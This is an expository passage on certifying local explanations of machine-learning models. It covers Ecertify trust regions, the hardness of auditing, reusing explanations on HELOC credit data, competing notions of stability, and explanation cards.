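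Another option is to choose a distribution of nearby inputs and limit the average error over it, as Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do for inputs made of yes-or-no features. In their distribution, each feature that differs from the explained input lowers a point's probability by a factor of exp(−σ), where the user chooses σ. They look for a linear explanation with at most k non-zero weights that matches the model exactly at the explained input and has a small average squared error elsewhere. The number of samples they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of features and does not depend on anything like F.

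Koriche and colleagues also bound how much the model's output varies, on average, among inputs that the explanation scores the same as the original. This variation is at most (1 + exp(−σ))^k times the explanation's average error. With four weights (k = 4), the factor is 16 when σ is 0, which makes all inputs equally likely, and about 1.7 when σ is 2. The guarantee does not identify a region in which every case is safe, because an average can stay low even if the explanation fails badly at a few points. It suits someone who wants an explanation to be right for most similar cases.

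Some auditors cannot choose their inputs. In *Auditing local explanations is hard*, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives a random set of real data points, the model's outputs for them, and an explanation and region for each. The auditor wants to estimate how often the explanations disagree too much with the model inside their regions. The amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of real data in the smallest region. With too little data, any auditing method's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explainer.

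That share can be tiny. In one of their examples, the data lies on three concentric spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere, applied within a ball around that point, either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. With ten features, that is at most about one data point in 20,000. Ecertify's users do not face this shortage if they can query the model freely, because they can generate as many points as they like inside a cube of any size. But if the cube contains hardly any real data, a clean result is little evidence of how the explanation would work for real people.

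## What do the regions show on real data, and do they make explanations stable?

Dhurandhar and colleagues could check Ecertify's answers on the synthetic function against the true half-width. Nobody knows the true half-width for a real model, so on real data they checked whether different search methods agreed. They also tried three uses for the regions: comparing explainers, reusing explanations, and finding inputs with similar explanations.

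### Four datasets

The experiments used two tabular datasets and two sets of photographs. HELOC, from the credit-scoring company FICO, contains applications for home equity lines of credit. Arrhythmia contains records of patients' heart rhythms. The table lists the model for each dataset and the sampling strategy the researchers judged best, weighing how soon its half-width settled against how long it took.

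| Dataset | Size of an input | Model | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 features | Gradient-boosted trees | unif |
| Arrhythmia | 195 features | Gradient-boosted trees | unif |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 pixels | VGG11, a neural network | unifI |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 pixels | ResNet50, a neural network | adaptI |

The experiments used five representative inputs from each dataset, each explained with both LIME and SHAP. With θ set to 0.75, the budget ranged from 10 to 10,000 queries per cube, and the results were averaged over ten runs.

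All three strategies were much faster than the optimiser ZO+, and they usually found roughly the same half-width. AdaptI was often the fastest because it found violations early and stopped. On CIFAR-10, ZO+ sometimes stopped without returning an answer.

All four methods use the same outer search and the same rule for lowering the cap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. As on the synthetic function, that rule alone could determine the answer. For ImageNet's roughly 50,000 pixels, it could put the first cap near 1/50,000 under every method, so the methods could agree even if their answer were wrong.

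Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested RISE, an explainer that returns no formula. It produces a mask that gives every pixel of an image an importance weight. To apply the mask to another image, they multiplied the two and passed the result to the model. They defined fidelity as one minus the absolute difference between the model's scores for the image with and without the mask. On two CIFAR-10 images, the three strategies again converged to similar half-widths. So the search works for different kinds of explanation, but under this definition of fidelity an uninformative mask can score perfectly. A mask that keeps every pixel at full strength leaves every image unchanged, so its fidelity is 1 everywhere and its trust region has no limit.

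### Does a wider region mean a better explanation?

LIME's regions were usually much wider than SHAP's. For one HELOC applicant, LIME's explanation had a fidelity of 0.87 and relied on the average age of the applicant's accounts and the number in good standing. SHAP's explanation, which typically matches the model exactly at the explained input, put most weight on an external risk score. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe SHAP's explanation as more informative about this applicant but less accurate for similar ones.

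For another HELOC applicant, SHAP's explanation had a region but LIME's did not, because LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input. The choice of θ can therefore determine which explainer does better. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest choosing the explainer based on the fidelity the user needs.

Some of the difference in width may come from the settings. On the tabular data, LIME's explanations used five features and SHAP's used ten. On ImageNet, LIME fitted each explanation to only 10 altered copies of the image, because making them was slow, while SHAP used 500 samples. Applying SHAP's shares to other inputs also requires converting them to slopes. If a feature is 0.1 above its average and has a share of 0.05, the slope is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. For the same share, the slope would be steeper if the feature were closer to its average. With a steep slope, the explanation can quickly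 diverge from the model as the feature changes.

Even with identical settings, a worse explanation can have the wider region. For example, the constant explanation e(x) = 0.5 has a fidelity of at least 0.9 wherever the model's output is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the bank lends to everyone above 0.50, it accepts some applicants in this range and rejects others, but the explanation gives no reason for either decision. At a θ of 0.75, the explanation meets the threshold wherever the output is between 0.25 and 0.75, which could be a very wide region for a model that rarely gives extreme scores.

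Width is more useful for comparing explanations that are equally detailed and about equally accurate at the input, because it shows which one stays accurate farther from that input.

### Reusing an explanation

If one explanation works for a whole region, a bank could give it to every applicant in that region. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested this on the HELOC training data, which covers just under 7,000 applicants. They picked an applicant at random, computed and certified a LIME explanation, removed everyone in its region, and repeated this until nobody was left. They had to compute explanations for only about a tenth of the applicants, and they report saving 80 per cent of the model queries. They left out the few applicants for whom LIME's explanation fell below θ.

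The result depends on a loose definition of "covered". An applicant counted as covered if they were within the region's range on the 60 per cent of features that LIME ranked highest. This is about 14 of the 23 features, so they could be outside the range on the other nine. When the rule required 80 per cent of the features, the regions covered almost no other applicants.

Cubes contain so few real people because a person must be within range on every feature to be inside one. As a rough illustration, if 80 per cent of applicants were within range on each feature, and the features were independent, only 0.6 per cent would be within range on all 23. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect that a denser dataset would allow a stricter rule, perhaps even one that requires applicants to be within range on every feature.

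Ecertify's guarantee covers only points inside the cube, so it does not apply to most of the applicants who received a reused explanation. Dhurandhar and colleagues instead measured the fidelity of the reused explanations directly. It averaged above 0.75, though it could still be lower for individual applicants.

The saving in queries also depends on how many LIME uses. The reported 80 per cent assumes LIME's default of 5,000 queries per explanation, but the paper's appendix gives 1,000 as the setting for HELOC. Certification has its own cost: at 1,000 queries per cube, up to 10,000 per input, or 8,220 with adaptI. If exactly a tenth of the applicants need an explanation, and c is the average cost of certifying one, the cost per applicant is

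0.1 × (LIME's queries + c)

Without reuse, the cost per applicant is simply LIME's queries. The table compares the two.

| Queries to certify one input (c) | Saving if LIME uses 5,000 | Saving if LIME uses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 8,220 | 74% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 70% | None: 10% more queries |

The reported saving is consistent with an average of about 5,000 queries per certification, which is plausible because failed tests stop early. At LIME's smaller setting, the same average would halve the saving, and a higher average could eliminate it.

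A bank can check a reused explanation without computing a trust region. It already queries the model to score each new applicant, so it can put the applicant's figures into an old formula, calculate the fidelity without further queries, and reuse the formula whenever fidelity is at least θ. However, a poor formula will sometimes give the right output for one person by coincidence. A trust region protects against this by also testing the surrounding inputs, though the 60 per cent rule removes much of that protection.

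### Are explanations more alike inside a region?

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested stability on HELOC. They certified LIME explanations for 22 randomly chosen applicants whose regions did not overlap. For each region, they then ran LIME afresh on applicants inside it and on 100 random applicants outside it, and compared the new explanations with the certified one.

| Average similarity to the certified explanation | Inside | Outside |
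|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five features in common | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation of the features | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The differences are about three and four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the first is small in practice. On average, explanations inside the region shared 4.25 of their five features with the certified explanation, and those outside shared 3.85. Two random sets of five from 23 features would share only about one. LIME seems to select much the same features for most applicants, inside or outside the region.

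The test also does not show that certification made the explanations more alike. Applicants inside a region are closer to the explained applicant than most of those outside it. Since LIME gives nearby samples more weight, it fits the explanations of two close neighbours to much the same part of the model. Explanations would probably be more alike inside any cube of that size, whether or not it passed the fidelity test. A fairer comparison would use cubes of equal size that failed it, or applicants at equal distances inside and outside the region, but Dhurandhar and colleagues tried neither.

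High fidelity puts only a loose limit on how much two explanations can differ. Suppose two linear explanations both meet a θ of 0.75 throughout a cube of half-width w. Each is within 0.25 of the model, so they are within 0.5 of each other. The gap between them is itself a linear function, and from one corner of the cube to the opposite one it can change by at most 1. If the weights differ by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, this means

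2w × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …) ≤ 1

With a half-width of 0.1, the differences can total as much as 5. The weights in the bank's formula were only 0.10 and −0.20, so a second explanation could reverse both signs and still pass.

### Three meanings of stability

A trust region measures whether an old explanation stays accurate when the input changes. Other researchers use "stability" for different properties. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether explanations stay similar when the explainer runs again on nearby inputs. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in the NeurIPS paper *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask whether the model's prediction stays the same when features are added to those the explanation selected.

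| What changes | What should stay the same | Work |
|---|---|---|
| The input, while the explanation is kept | The explanation's accuracy | Dhurandhar and colleagues |
| The input, with a new explanation each time | The explanation | Günther and colleagues |
| The set of features that the model sees | The model's prediction | Jin and colleagues |

An explanation can be accurate over a wide region even though new explanations computed nearby would be completely different. For example, the constant 0.5 is within 0.01 of the one-feature model g(x) = 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x) everywhere. But an explainer that reports the model's slope would return values between −10 and 10, with the sign flipping about every 0.003. Conversely, an explainer can return the same slope at two nearby points even though the explanation from one is inaccurate at the other. If a model returns 0.2 below zero and 0.8 above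 it, the slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, but an explanation computed on the left, with an output of 0.2 and a slope of 0, is wrong by 0.6 on the right.

Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if there are a radius r and a constant δ such that, for any two points x and y within r of the explained input,

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖

Here E(x) is the explanation computed at x. This condition must hold for every pair of points, so the averages from HELOC could not establish it.

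Stability matters because it can make an explanation informative. Suppose an auditor knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output for one applicant. Many functions in the class would give that output. An explanation is informative if it narrows these functions down to a less complex set, using a standard measure of complexity: how well the set can fit random labels. Ruling out a few functions is not enough. An explanation that only repeats the model's output has perfect fidelity at the input, but it rules out none of the functions that match that output.

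By this standard, popular explanations of complex models often fail. For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the slope at one point is uninformative, because bending any function in the class within a tiny neighbourhood of the point can give it the required slope without changing it elsewhere. SHAP draws on a much larger part of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such trees can fit any sample with leaves so small that they barely affect the averages behind the SHAP values. SHAP becomes informative if the depth is limited.

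The paper's main result on stability concerns functions whose slopes are limited in size but can change abruptly. For these functions, a slope becomes informative only when it comes with a guarantee of local stability, which rules out sharp bends nearby.

A trust region would also meet their standard, by a similar argument. If outputs range from 0 to 1 and a cube truly passes at a θ of 0.75, the model's output must stay within 0.25 of the explanation throughout the cube. Many functions that match the model at the explained input break this condition. The explanation and its region are therefore informative together, even if the explanation is a constant, as long as real inputs can fall in the cube. This makes the standard easy to meet, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much anyone learns from an explanation.

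Jin and colleagues work with explanations that select a set of features, such as the most important patches of a photograph. They blank out everything else and look at the model's prediction. In one example, the model still predicted a loggerhead turtle from the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to a coral reef.

They call an explanation hard stable at radius r if adding any r or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability replaces this all-or-nothing test with the stability rate, the share of such additions that leave it unchanged. Their algorithm estimates the rate by sampling additions at random. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance of error, it needs

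N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples, using natural logarithms. For a margin of 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence, 150 are enough, however many features the input has. If every sampled addition leaves the prediction unchanged, they also certify hard stability, but only in the sense that a random addition has at most a chance ε of changing the prediction. That is the same kind of promise as purity, and it takes the same number of samples.

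The method was tested on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, with the top quarter of the patches kept as the explanation. For the image models, LIME and SHAP, whose trust regions differed so much in width, both had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all methods did better than a random selection. For a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart.

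### Publishing the region with the explanation

In 2026, some of the same researchers proposed giving people this kind of information directly, with plain instructions on what a reader may conclude (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). They cite the trust-region paper among earlier work on robustness. One of their cards contains advice for a rejected loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and it also applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. Because the model is a decision tree, its provider can read the exact limits of such regions from the tree's leaves instead of estimating them by sampling.

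SHAP values are provably informative if they come with a region in which each value stays within a stated tolerance, and if the tolerances add up to less than the larger of the model's output and one minus that output. For an output of 0.6, a total below 0.6 is enough.

Stable SHAP values can mislead. In a model of heart disease, the SHAP values for age rose with age among patients similar to one man, which suggests that the model would give him a higher risk if he were older. But changing only his age lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values of his other features can also depend on his age, and a plot for age alone omits those changes. The card therefore shows how much the prediction itself changes with the feature.

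Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers meet the transparency rules of the EU AI Act, which apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. They leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a reason to certify explanations separately from predictions. It constructs two models that differ only in the weight they give to one feature. That feature is zero throughout the test data, so the models make identical predictions there and get the same results on every check of accuracy or confidence. Once the feature becomes active, one model's accuracy is 0.82 and the other's is 0.41. The paper's fidelity measure, which compares a model's sensitivity to each feature with that of a reference model, distinguishes the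 two models.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against this failure before deployment without access to its internals, which would rule out certifying models available only through a vendor's interface. Their proof assumes that the tester sees outputs only for inputs like the test data, so it does not apply to Ecertify, which chooses its own inputs and varies every feature, including one that has always been zero.

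Suppose the hidden feature has a weight of 1, and the explanation ignores it but is otherwise perfect. In a cube of half-width 0.5, the error exceeds 0.25 at half of all points, so a handful of random queries would almost certainly reveal it. A backdoor that needs several features to take particular values at once is much harder to catch. The points that trigger it might fill so little of the cube that Ecertify would miss them and certify the region.
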